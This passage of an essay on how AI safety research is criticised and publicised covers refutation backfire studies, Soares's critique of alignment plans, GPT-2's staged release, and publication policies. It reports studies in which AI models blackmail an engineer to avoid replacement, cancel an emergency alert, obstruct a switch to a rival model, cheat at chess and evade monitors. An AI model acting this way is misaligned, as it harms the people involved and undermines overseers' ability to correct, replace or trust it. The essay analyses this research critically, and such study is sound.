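| 2, after a week | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3 (408 people), after a week, easy pattern | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, after a week, hard pattern | 5.11 | 5.08 |

Ecker and colleagues found a small backfire in their first experiment, but it disappeared when they repeated the test with more people. Across all three experiments, people who had seen only the correction averaged 5.01, and people who had seen nothing averaged 5.06. They concluded that it is safe to repeat a false claim when correcting it, though they still advise against repeating it more than necessary.

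Later work has mostly agreed. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier vaccine study that had reported a backfire, but used several questions to measure each belief instead of one, and did not find the effect. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests why one other study may have found a backfire. That study's corrections denied claims that nobody had made, which was odd, and readers may have looked for a reason. This explanation is unproven, but it suggests that a critic of an obscure idea should say who holds it and why it needs an answer.

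Whitney Phillips, a media scholar, argues that even hostile news coverage can help online extremists by giving them a bigger audience. Ecker and colleagues measured how a correction changes a reader's beliefs, but not how many more people hear of an idea once a well-known critic writes about it, or whether its author gains standing from the attention. The comparison with safety research is loose, because extremists may want only attention, while someone who proposes a safeguard usually wants to know whether it works.

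### How far this applies to technical proposals

The experiments suggest that a clear refutation won't persuade most new readers of the idea it attacks, but they cannot rule out that a few will adopt it. Participants who had never seen a false claim scored about 5 out of 10, presumably because they were guessing. If 1% of those who saw the correction had become complete believers and scored 10, the group's average would have risen by only 0.05, too little for the experiments to detect. Adoption by 1% of readers could still matter if thousands of people read the refutation.

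A technical proposal is also harder to refute than a claim about Iraq or vaccines. Fact-checkers can usually point to a record or a large body of studies, but nobody has built the AI systems that many safety proposals are meant for, so readers have to judge one argument against another. Supporters may also have spent years on a proposal or depend on it for funding, so changing their minds could mean changing jobs. Participants in these experiments were not asked to do anything like that.

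In other ways, technical readers may be easier to persuade. They are used to following arguments, and a refutation gives them reasons. Ecker and colleagues deliberately left explanations out of their corrections, because earlier research had found that people remember a correction better when it includes details. The lack of explanation may be why the effect in their second experiment had vanished within a week. A critic who explains why an agent might lie could reasonably hope for a longer-lasting effect.

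A better test would use professionals. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes a trial in which researchers questioned teachers on 18 common myths about the brain. After 45 days, the teachers read explanations of why nine of the myths were false, then answered the questions again. Someone could run a similar trial with safety researchers, using weak proposals in place of myths, and ask them a year later what they were working on.

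### A rough calculation

Suppose 600 people support asking the agent, and a refutation persuades 20% of them, or 120 people, to give up the idea. The refutation also introduces the idea to 5,000 new readers, and 1% of them, or 50 people, adopt it despite the criticism. The idea then has 70 fewer supporters, not accounting for the time the critic spent. If the percentages and the number of new readers stay the same, the result depends on how many supporters the idea had to begin with.

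| Supporters before | Give up the idea | New supporters | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 40 more |
| 250 | 50 | 50 | None |
| 600 | 120 | 50 | 70 fewer |
| 3,000 | 600 | 50 | 550 fewer |

Silence is better when the idea has fewer than 250 supporters. It is also better somewhat above that number, because the critic could spend the time on something else. Criticizing an experiment that newspapers have already reported does little harm, since a critic can hardly make it much better known. The break-even point is one existing supporter for every 20 new readers the critic brings, so it rises with the size of the critic's audience. A critic who brings 50,000 new readers should leave the idea alone unless it has at least 2,500 supporters, while one who brings only 500 can take it on when it has 25. Famous researchers should therefore be slower to attack obscure ideas, and could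 leave many of them to colleagues with smaller audiences.

The numbers are invented, and small changes to them matter:

- If half of the 120 people return to the idea after a few months, the net loss of supporters falls from 70 to 10.
- If 2.4% of new readers adopt the idea instead of 1%, the refutation achieves nothing.
- If 1,000 of the new readers would have come across the idea anyway, without the criticism, and 5% of them would have adopted it, silence would also have produced 50 new supporters. The refutation then leaves the idea with 120 fewer supporters than silence would have.

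The critic could also be wrong. If the idea is sound, persuading 70 people to abandon it does harm. A critic who is 80% sure that the idea is bad should expect a benefit of 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 70, or 42. A critic who is only 50% sure should expect none. This matters a lot in AI safety, where experienced people often disagree about which ideas are weak.

Counting supporters also gives them all equal weight. If one of the 50 people who support an obscure idea runs a company's monitoring, persuading that person could matter more than everything else in the calculation. But the critic could write to that person privately, without telling 5,000 others about the idea.

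### What happened when Soares criticised his colleagues' plans

In July 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a critique of about a dozen plans for making AI safe. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point suddenly extend far beyond its training, while its good behaviour would not. He called this the "sharp left turn" and argued that almost none of the plans dealt with it. He said he admired the people involved and was glad some were trying to avoid the problem altogether, but that too few were trying to solve it.

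Most of the critique consisted of imaginary conversations between Soares and named researchers. He showed a few of these to the people concerned, but this delayed publication, so he skipped most of the others. Several researchers then told him he had misdescribed their work. He had attributed to one group the idea that people could ask an AI trained to be truthful whether it was planning to deceive them. An author of the group's paper replied that truthfulness alone was never meant as a plan for the central problems. A researcher on another project, which tries to find out what an AI model knows, said the team explicitly did not rely on asking a model whether it was being deceptive, because the model might not know.

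Another reader said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases instead of quoting what people had written. This is good advice because readers can check a quotation even if the critic has misunderstood it, but quoting doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. At Stuart Armstrong's request, Soares used real quotations and emails in his case, and Armstrong still replied that Soares had picked out a minor part of his method.

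Other replies showed what the real disagreement was. One of the researchers Soares had portrayed agreed that his plans didn't deal much with a sharp left turn, and said this was because he didn't expect one. Another gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right, and said that he was worried too but didn't see why Soares was so confident. The critique was therefore weak as a refutation of particular plans, because it depended on a prediction that many of the researchers behind them rejected. It was more useful for showing researchers what they disagreed about. At least one person who had criticised another researcher's approach also changed their mind in the comments after he explained it.

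### Arguing with people who have already decided

Soares later wrote that he no longer thought it worth trying to settle old disagreements with particular colleagues. By his own very rough estimates, he had spent 100 hours on Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, and 105 on four other people, without reaching agreement. He had tried facilitated discussions, written debates and ordinary arguments, and none had helped much.

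He still recommended writing arguments down, because they can persuade bystanders even when they don't persuade their target. If bystanders count, a public refutation takes little time per person persuaded. If the critic in the earlier example spent 40 hours writing and 20 answering comments, the 70 fewer supporters would have taken less than an hour each. Soares had spent about 200 hours on five people, whose views shifted only slightly. But those five held influential positions, so even small shifts might have mattered more than persuading many ordinary readers.

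*Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* is more hopeful, mainly because it allows more time. A debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would improve very suddenly never really ended in agreement, but years later an essay by Christiano helped some people stop talking past each other on the same question. Holden Karnofsky, one of the people on Soares's list, was once sceptical of MIRI's approach, but his views changed over several years. A critic who checks after a month may therefore conclude too early that a refutation has failed. Still, a few successes over many years don't justify repeating the same argument every few months. Christiano's essay seems to have worked because it framed the question in a new way.

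### Showing the critique to its target first

Soares's trouble with imaginary conversations suggests that critics should send their drafts to the people they criticise. His colleague Rob Bensinger argued against making this a rule. Bensinger had written a post on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares, praising OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan, although they disagreed with the plan, and challenging Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. He also reported Yudkowsky's impression that neither company had a plan. A reader asked why they hadn't shown the companies a draft.

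Someone who had interviewed many forum writers answered that a rule like this would frighten people into silence. It had already doubled or tripled the burden of writing about organisations, they said, and had stopped people from publishing important things. Bensinger agreed. He wanted writers to be free to send a draft, or to send the post after publishing it. He also thought it healthy for people to make mistakes in public and accept correction in the comments, and he offered to publicise any reply from the companies.

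His critic thought these arguments applied much better to nervous newcomers than to MIRI. MIRI's staff were well known and paid for their work, and they could easily have written to the companies. Readers would also take their criticism seriously even when it was flawed, which might discourage less prominent people who disagreed.

The critic was probably right about this post. Anthropic could have said by email whether it had a plan, and most readers had no way to check. But Bensinger was right to resist a general rule that critics should contact an organisation first. Anyone can read OpenAI's published plan and argue about whether it would work, so a student who wants to criticise it shouldn't need to contact OpenAI beforehand. A critic who does send a draft can set a short deadline so that the company can't hold up publication by delaying its reply.

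The case for sending a draft is stronger when a famous researcher criticises a newcomer. The newcomer is unlikely to suppress the criticism, and a few days' notice would give them time to correct a misunderstanding or prepare a reply.

### Private feedback, and criticising a whole class of ideas

If only 50 people support the idea of asking the agent, it is usually best to message the idea's author privately. This brings the idea no new readers and spares the author public embarrassment. If the author agrees, they can correct the post, and their supporters may trust that correction more than an attack from a stranger. Bensinger's critic similarly suggested that established researchers could look for flawed but promising work by lesser-known people and point out what is valuable in it.

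But a private message doesn't help the next person who has the same idea. Bensinger worried that knowledge would stay with a few people on private email threads. The author may also ignore the message while the idea spreads. The critic can then write publicly and, if the author did reply, will already know how they answer the objection.

Critics can also refute a whole class of ideas at once. Suppose ten proposals, with 60 supporters each, share the flaw of trusting an AI's account of its own conduct. On the earlier assumptions, refuting one proposal would persuade 12 people and create 50 new supporters, so refuting all ten separately could add a net 380 supporters. A single refutation of the shared flaw could persuade 120 of the 600 and reach only one set of new readers. It would also give newcomers an answer before they post, and no single author would have to take all the criticism.

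The reply on the Alignment Forum recommended something like this. Its example was an approach in which an AI learns what people want by interacting with them. Researchers who doubt that such an AI would accept correction could discuss the problem in one dedicated place instead of under every post about the approach. Authors could then ask for help with details without defending the foundations each time. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* similarly allows a pastor who wants advice on running his church to decline to debate whether God exists, provided he has thought about that question responsibly at some other time.

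General criticism can easily become too vague to be useful. A reader quoted by Astral Codex Ten said that if criticism is vague enough, nobody feels attacked, and everyone can agree with it and change nothing. Another, who had studied development economics, said that general criticisms in that field often come from specific failures that outsiders don't know about, so outsiders can't tell what the critics mean. A refutation of a whole class of safety ideas therefore needs at least one worked example, preferably a well-known proposal whose author can easily respond.

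Readers may also apply the lesson of a refutation too widely. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos that taught people to spot manipulative techniques. The videos had a few small unwanted effects, and some viewers became worse at judging content that wasn't manipulative, perhaps because they had started to see the techniques everywhere. Similarly, someone who reads why an AI's account of its own conduct is unreliable might reject any safeguard that uses such accounts, even one that checks them against a separate record of the AI's actions. The critic can reduce this risk by describing a version of the idea that would work.

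## What does publicity for a safety result do to the field?

When a frontier company announces a safety result, millions of people may hear about it, and most of them will see only a headline. If the company in the monitoring case published its finding, newspapers might report that AI agents evade monitoring one time in eight. A student might read that and decide to work on monitoring, a foundation might pay for better tools, and a legislator might ask other companies for their miss rates. But readers might also think the figure covers everything AI agents do, when it covers only their harmful actions. One political party might take up the issue, and the other might reject it for that reason. If the planted actions later turned out to be unusually hard to catch, people who remembered the headline might trust the next warning less.

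There is little evidence on how many recruits or how much money a headline brings, but there is some on how it affects opinion. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 people in the United States answer questions about AI, read several pages of articles, and answer similar questions again. Of these, 97 read warnings of catastrophe, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially. The others read neutral explanations of AI, and it made little or no difference whether these described AI in human terms, such as how models "think". A warning's claims therefore seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human. The task took 38 minutes on average, so the experiment can't show whether the change in views lasted or led anyone to act.

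### Where exaggeration starts

Universities deserve much of the blame when headlines overstate their health research, though researchers often blame journalists. In a 2014 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues looked for three kinds of exaggeration by comparing 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories about the same research.

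| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice stronger than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, and some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But journalists work from press releases, so at least some of the exaggeration in the news probably came from the releases. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. If that holds for AI, a company could announce its results more carefully without losing much attention.

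### GPT-2: withholding a model in public

In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The company released the two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 124 million in the smallest.

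Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought its model might be too dangerous to release. Some machine-learning researchers, including Anima Anandkumar, accused the company of hype, saying it was spreading fear about the model while preventing other scientists from checking its claims. The complaint was reasonable, because a company gains when people believe its product is unusually powerful, and outsiders couldn't test the full model.

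Publicity alone doesn't explain what OpenAI did next. It arranged for four universities to study the model. Cornell examined whether people would fall for disinformation written by GPT-2, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas tried to detect its output. A company that wanted only headlines could have stopped in February. (OpenAI could have wanted both attention and caution, of course, and its critics didn't need to show that the caution was fake.)

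The university agreements also limited how far reputation could affect publication. The universities needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, but OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. However, OpenAI decided what counted as a safety ground. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises another problem, that people with early access to a model may fear losing it if they share unflattering outputs.

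OpenAI also watched public forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2. It found no direct misuse, only talk of it among people who showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had prompted the talk, so the publicity probably attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about. Those people did little with the idea, but the same publicity might have been more dangerous if the model had been more usable. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, who don't usually discuss their plans on public forums.

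Secrecy didn't last long either. Two researchers at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to prove that they could. A student in Munich also replicated it but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had accepted that motivated people could reproduce the model whether or not OpenAI released it.

It is hard to say whether the warning was right. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse over nine months, which could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, that the delay helped, or that the misuse was well hidden. The effect on other researchers is clearer. The team behind Grover, another text generator, also released its model in stages, and Hugging Face held back some of its own models. OpenAI's staff discussed the release in Congress. Some of this might have happened without the headlines, but if OpenAI had delayed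 the release quietly, other laboratories would have had no example to follow.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the staged release sparked debate and that some people still recommended the method. Its author, Irene Solaiman, had also led OpenAI's report, so the paper is not an entirely independent source.

### The blackmail tests

The second case is a safety test rather than a model release. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for a new model, Claude Opus 4. One test it described placed the model in a fictional company with access to the company's email. The messages revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. Improve the News' *Anthropic's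 Claude Opus 4 Found to Blackmail Developers in Tests* gives the rate as 84%.

A month later Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models from several companies and called the behaviour "agentic misalignment". According to *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert, which led to the death of a fictional executive.

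In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, as saying that he went through hundreds of prompts before Claude reliably produced blackmail. The team made the chief executive unreachable, had employees try and fail to change the decision, and set an imminent deadline, each of which made it harder for the model to find a harmless way out. But the finished prompts also worked on other companies' models without any changes. This is the strongest part of the result, because a quirk of Claude's training would probably not have carried over so well.

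Anthropic disclosed the main limitations. Its researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real uses would usually offer other options. They called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived". In a version of the test that asked Claude whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that it was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The 96% figure comes from a version without that question. This suggests that tests may understate the problem if models recognise them as tests, though the two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways.

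### What happened to the 96%

Some journalists reported the caveats. In May, Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived", and Nolan's article on the June study quotes the limitations at length, though under a headline about the 96%. Later accounts were less precise. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Claude misbehaved in as many as 96% of "tested scenarios", and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* used a similar phrase. The figure describes repeated runs of one carefully constructed situation, but a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had tried a hundred different situations and found blackmail in 96 of them.

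Specialists simplified the results too. LawAI, a research institute, wrote that a conflict between a model's goal and the user's was enough to produce subterfuge. But it had just reported that two models leaked company secrets in only 4% and 6% of runs, while others did so in 99% or 100%. A forum post defending the research, *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, puts the blackmail rate for all the models above 80%, although two of Nolan's five figures are exactly 80% and one is 79%.

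As with the university press releases, some of the exaggeration started at the institution that did the research, in this case Anthropic. Its short announcement on social media said that the blackmail had emerged "despite only harmless business instructions", which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of prompts and the blocking of the model's other options. Lynch explained these openly in his own posts, but many people would have seen only the announcement.

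Publicity may have influenced the research too. On a forum for programmers, one commenter suspected that Anthropic had tested other companies' models partly because the May headlines had all been about Claude. If so, concern about PR improved the science, because the comparison with other models makes the finding hard to dismiss.

The 96% blackmail rate needs context, because it could be a poor guide to what one customer will experience and still describe a problem worth fixing. Suppose an office AI agent can blackmail someone only if it can send email without approval, learns that a person plans to replace it, finds a damaging secret about that person, and has nobody else to appeal to. If each condition independently holds in one deployment in ten, an invented figure, all four hold in one in 10,000. If agents blackmail 96% of the time when all four hold, a company with 1,000 agents should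 expect about 0.1 cases, and an industry with a million agents should expect 96.

### Is a contrived test worth publishing?

The harshest critic, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". He also objected, more carefully, that Anthropic had not described a realistic danger. He wanted an account of a real situation in which a model might receive messages like those in the test, respond in the same way, and do harm. He found the scenario so odd that he couldn't tell what its real equivalent would be, or whether the model's behaviour would be wrong there.

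Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the company doesn't want Claude to blackmail anyone, even in an unrealistic situation. He said Anthropic had trained the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so any case where it clearly wasn't showed that the training had failed. He added that more realistic tests were the longer-term goal and that he would welcome better attempts.

Others defended odd test scenarios more directly. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* argues that real deployments are often bizarre too, because of common prompting techniques and bugs in the surrounding software. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* accepts that the prompts are unlikely, but suggests measuring how long people need to produce the behaviour. If a company reported both the 96% and, for example, that a typical user would need three weeks of trying, readers would learn far more than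 from either number alone.

Nostalgebraist then tried to make the scenario more realistic by having the fictional staff behave more professionally and turning the replacement into an ordinary switch to a competing model. He ran three variants ten times each. Claude blackmailed someone in only one of the 30 runs, but in about half it tried to obstruct the change, sometimes by leaking news of the affair or inventing technical problems. He found this more alarming than Anthropic's own results.

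In one of the variants, he later removed a sentence from the instructions that told the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. None of the ten runs then showed any sign of self-preservation. But Lynch also reported that blackmail continued in Anthropic's original scenario without that sentence. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on wording in at least one case, but that sentence doesn't explain all of it.

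Publicity helped in this exchange by drawing a capable critic who disliked the study enough to run his own. His results neither fully supported nor fully undermined Anthropic's. Thirty runs by one person are a small experiment, but readers learned more from them than from the argument about whether the original was serious. The runs also took little effort, because Anthropic had published enough for him to adapt its scenario.

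### The comparison with chimpanzees

The most systematic criticism came in July 2025 from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They thought much of this work repeated the mistakes researchers made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach language to apes.

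The ape research also attracted a lot of publicity. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Journalists and scientists were thrilled, and researchers could become famous by confirming that apes could learn language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was mostly repeated requests for an orange. After he published, funders withdrew from the field.

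Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the work on scheming:

1. Researchers rely too much on anecdotes. In a widely repeated story, the model GPT-4 tricked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. In fact, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model.
2. Many studies lack a hypothesis or a suitable control. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. That could simply show that models follow instructions.
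3. It is often unclear what would count as evidence of scheming. A model with conflicting instructions about shutting down may waver between them, just as it might waver between recommending two desserts, but only the shutdown version sounds menacing.
4. Researchers describe the results in language that assumes too much. One paper used "pretending" and related words 137 times, although it is uncertain what pretence means for a system that can play many roles.

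They use the blackmail study as an example of the third problem. Its scenario closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal, so it shows that models can produce blackmail but gives little evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere.

Summerfield and colleagues are fair to the work they criticise. They praise the field for sharing its code and data. In discussing a study of cheating at chess, they accept that OpenAI's o3 often tried to rewrite the board, since it tried in 74% of games. They object only to the study counting odd moves as cheating, because the model may just be playing badly. They also say that AI scheming is possible and that they want better methods because the risk could be serious.

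They respond to several likely objections. One is that anecdotes are enough to reveal a worst case. They reply that one bad line call doesn't show whether a tennis player is cheating or made a mistake. Another is that AI is too dangerous to wait for strong evidence. They reply that judging evidence by how much is at stake encourages groupthink, and that work which isn't credible harms the whole field. They concede that speed matters more in AI research than in ape research, because apes don't become much better at language every few months, while AI models improve so quickly that a careful study may arrive too late to be useful. They still think researchers have favoured speed too heavily.

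Hubinger's defence answers part of the third criticism. A single clear failure shows that training hasn't eliminated a behaviour, and Anthropic's main claim needed little more. But it can't show how often models misbehave, and many readers took the 96% as a measure of that. The experiment by Hou and colleagues also weakens the fourth criticism somewhat, because human-sounding language barely changed readers' views. But it tested neutral explanations, and a word such as "blackmail" may have more effect than a phrase such as "smart engines".

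So far, the blackmail research has not declined as the ape research did. In 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up describing four more failures in simulations, including an AI agent secretly changing code and another helping users commit fraud, and stated in the summary that these were "not real-world incidents". According to Gulf News, Anthropic also linked the blackmail to stories about evil AI on the internet. That fits Summerfield and colleagues' view that a model may be acting out a role, but, as thezvi points out, an agent that copies a villain can still do damage. The security incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 made it harder to dismiss harmful agents as fiction, but they involved break-ins, so they don't confirm anything about blackmail.

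### The charge that fear serves the company

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, published an essay about his fears for the future of AI. He called the technology "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day. He accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending the rules to favour a company over the public or its rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

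Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge and stressed how much he had in common with Vice President JD Vance. In a statement quoted by Crypto News Navigator, Amodei said Anthropic and the administration both wanted powerful AI to benefit Americans and the country to keep its lead.

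Sacks's accusation resembles the one against OpenAI in 2019, when Clark worked there and helped write its report on GPT-2. In both cases a company described its own technology as dangerous and might have gained from being believed. The motive Sacks suggested is plausible in general, because a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a startup can. But it doesn't fit well with one important case, Anthropic's support for California's 2025 law on frontier AI, because that law puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

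Anthropic's motive doesn't settle whether the blackmail results are true, and the same applies to its unflattering studies of its own products. Nostalgebraist could check the blackmail results by running tests himself. Clark's description of AI as a creature is harder to check because it comes from an essay about how to think of the technology. A company that mixes such essays with experimental results makes it easier for opponents to dismiss both.

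The political response may have mattered more than the argument. Once a White House adviser has called safety warnings a business strategy, his supporters have a reason to distrust the next one before they read it. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, publicly defended Anthropic, but because he is a prominent Democratic donor, his support may have made the company look more partisan to Republicans. Amodei's appeal to shared goals was probably a better way to reach them, though opponents of the administration could see it as deference.

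### Can warnings come too early?

In 2023 many leading AI scientists and company heads said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and governments began to take the possibility seriously. A writer on an effective altruism forum worried that this outreach had succeeded too soon, because he thought AI that could threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away. If so, people in 2028 might look back on the 2023 warnings as silly, just when the real danger was approaching. Politicians who had risked their reputations on the issue would be reluctant to do so again.

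He suggested that researchers say openly that they don't know when the danger will come, and that it could take decades. He also advised them not to antagonise people working on present-day harms such as bias, who might appear to have been right.

Readers disagreed about whether a backlash was likely. One thought AI would keep doing more impressive things, so few people would accuse the early warners of raising a false alarm. The author agreed that this was plausible. Another expected a backlash because people would enjoy useful AI products and conclude that the warnings had held back something harmless. A third replied that AI would cause enough visible harm to keep people worried, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide.

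By late 2026 the third reader's prediction looks best, although the author's test date is still two years away. AI agents have broken into real organisations, so it is hard to claim that nothing has happened. The backlash he feared has partly arrived, but Sacks argued that the people making the predictions stood to profit, not that the predictions had failed. Waiting a few years would not have protected Anthropic from Sacks's charge, and might have made it worse, since the company would have had more money at stake.

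The advice about uncertainty still seems right. A researcher who says that a danger will come "within five years" can be embarrassed if nothing has happened by 2028, which isn't a risk for one who says it "could come within ten years, or much later". Headline writers tend to drop the "or much later", so the researcher may be blamed for the shorter version anyway. That is a reason to put the uncertainty in the opening sentence of an announcement, where an editor is less likely to cut it.

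### The trouble with the word "safety"

Another complaint, made in an essay from the early days of image generators, is that when a company blocks rude or sexual outputs and calls this "AI safety", people who dislike the filter come to dislike the field. The author found many users equating AI safety with censorship in social media posts about it. He thought companies often installed filters to avoid lawsuits, and should say so. He also suggested separate terms for reducing bias and for preventing catastrophe.

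One reader saw a political danger, since many conservatives and libertarians already believed that technology companies censored them. The author replied that people on the left were frustrated too, for example by filters that blocked sex education. Another reader doubted that a few posts showed anything about public opinion. This reader said that the quarrel between people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about bias was much older than the filters, and that changing the filters wouldn't end it.

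The sceptical reader was right that posts found by searching for "AI safety" can't show what most people think. But governments have since treated the word "safety" as a problem. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Neither decision proves that content filters damaged the reputation of research on catastrophic risks, since both governments had other reasons. The British decision does suggest that officials thought content filtering and catastrophic risk were easy to confuse and wanted to separate them.

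A reader who thinks "safety" means blocking offensive jokes may assume that the tool in the monitoring paper missed 12% of such jokes. The company can prevent this by leaving "safety" out of the headline and saying what the tool is supposed to catch, such as an agent deleting files or copying private data without permission.

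## What rules for deciding have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Other people have already proposed rules for decisions like the one the managers face in the monitoring case, and a few organisations have tried one. Some rules cover which papers to release, while others cover only procedure, such as who should read a paper first.

William Saunders gives a reason for having rules in *Principles for the AGI Race*. (He is a former OpenAI researcher, not the Kyle Saunders who wrote about the studies OpenAI reportedly dropped.) He points out that people had plausible arguments about consequences both for joining the Manhattan Project and for using its bombs on Japan, so he prefers rules that limit the damage if the people following them turn out to be wrong. A manager who feels sure that the monitoring paper would do harm may be wrong too, and it is harder to bend a rule that the company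 adopted before anyone knew the result.

### Publish unless the details are dangerous

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, thinks researchers should usually publish as openly as possible, so that others can check the work, build on it and look for ways to prevent harm. If publication carries a risk, researchers can delay publishing part of the work.

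Under this rule, the company would publish the 12% figure now and withhold the list of missed actions until it had fixed the flaw. It could also warn other companies privately. The Partnership notes that it is often unclear whom to warn about a danger from AI, since no company can fix, for example, the human tendency to believe fake videos. It is easier to know whom to warn about the monitoring flaw, because only a handful of companies are likely to run similar tools.

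The main weakness is that the company usually decides what counts as dangerous. One risk the Partnership lists is that a company might restrict its releases in the name of responsibility when it really wants to protect its intellectual property.

A delay also protects nobody once an outsider finds the same flaw. In late 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, Mark Chen of OpenAI told researchers to stop asking the company's models about cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The article relays a report by The Information, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Such a breakthrough would be dangerous, since banks would need time to test a fix before attackers knew of the weakness. But on the day the report appeared, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on one of the areas Chen had named, and said they had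 no practical consequences for today's security systems. Chen had compared the danger with recent flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and two security firms had found those flaws separately.

If ten outside groups each have a 5% chance per month of discovering the monitoring flaw, the chance that at least one finds it within three months is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The company should therefore use a hazard exception to gain time for the repair, and shouldn't count on keeping the flaw secret for long.

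### Weigh each paper separately

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said the company considers releases case by case, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI development. It judges each paper separately because safety research and other AI research overlap. One forum commenter said Anthropic's published work on the inner workings of models had helped someone else make models more capable.

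Olah's formula doesn't include embarrassment. The monitoring paper should do well under the formula because other companies could use the finding but would learn almost nothing from it about building a more powerful model. At least in this short version, the formula also omits misuse, which a sensible reviewer would add.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described a simpler policy on a podcast: "we publish our safety research". A forum writer doubted this after counting only about five papers in a year from Anthropic's large safety team, plus a report on its tests of models. This was an outsider's rough count, and good research can take a long time, so it doesn't show that Anthropic withheld any finished work.

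Another forum user had heard a more mundane explanation, that few people at Anthropic had enough knowledge and discretion to judge work that was probably fine to publish, and those people were busy. If that is right, it illustrates the main weakness of case-by-case weighing, which is that reviewers may not have time for every paper. Suppose researchers submit ten papers a month and the reviewers have time for six. After a year, 48 papers will be waiting, although nobody has rejected any of them. Researchers who expect a long wait may stop submitting papers. A company could reduce this problem by letting researchers publish if no reviewer objects within 30 days.

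### Keep results private by default

MIRI, the nonprofit where Soares works, went furthest towards secrecy. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, announced that most of its results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release one only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. His main argument went roughly like this:

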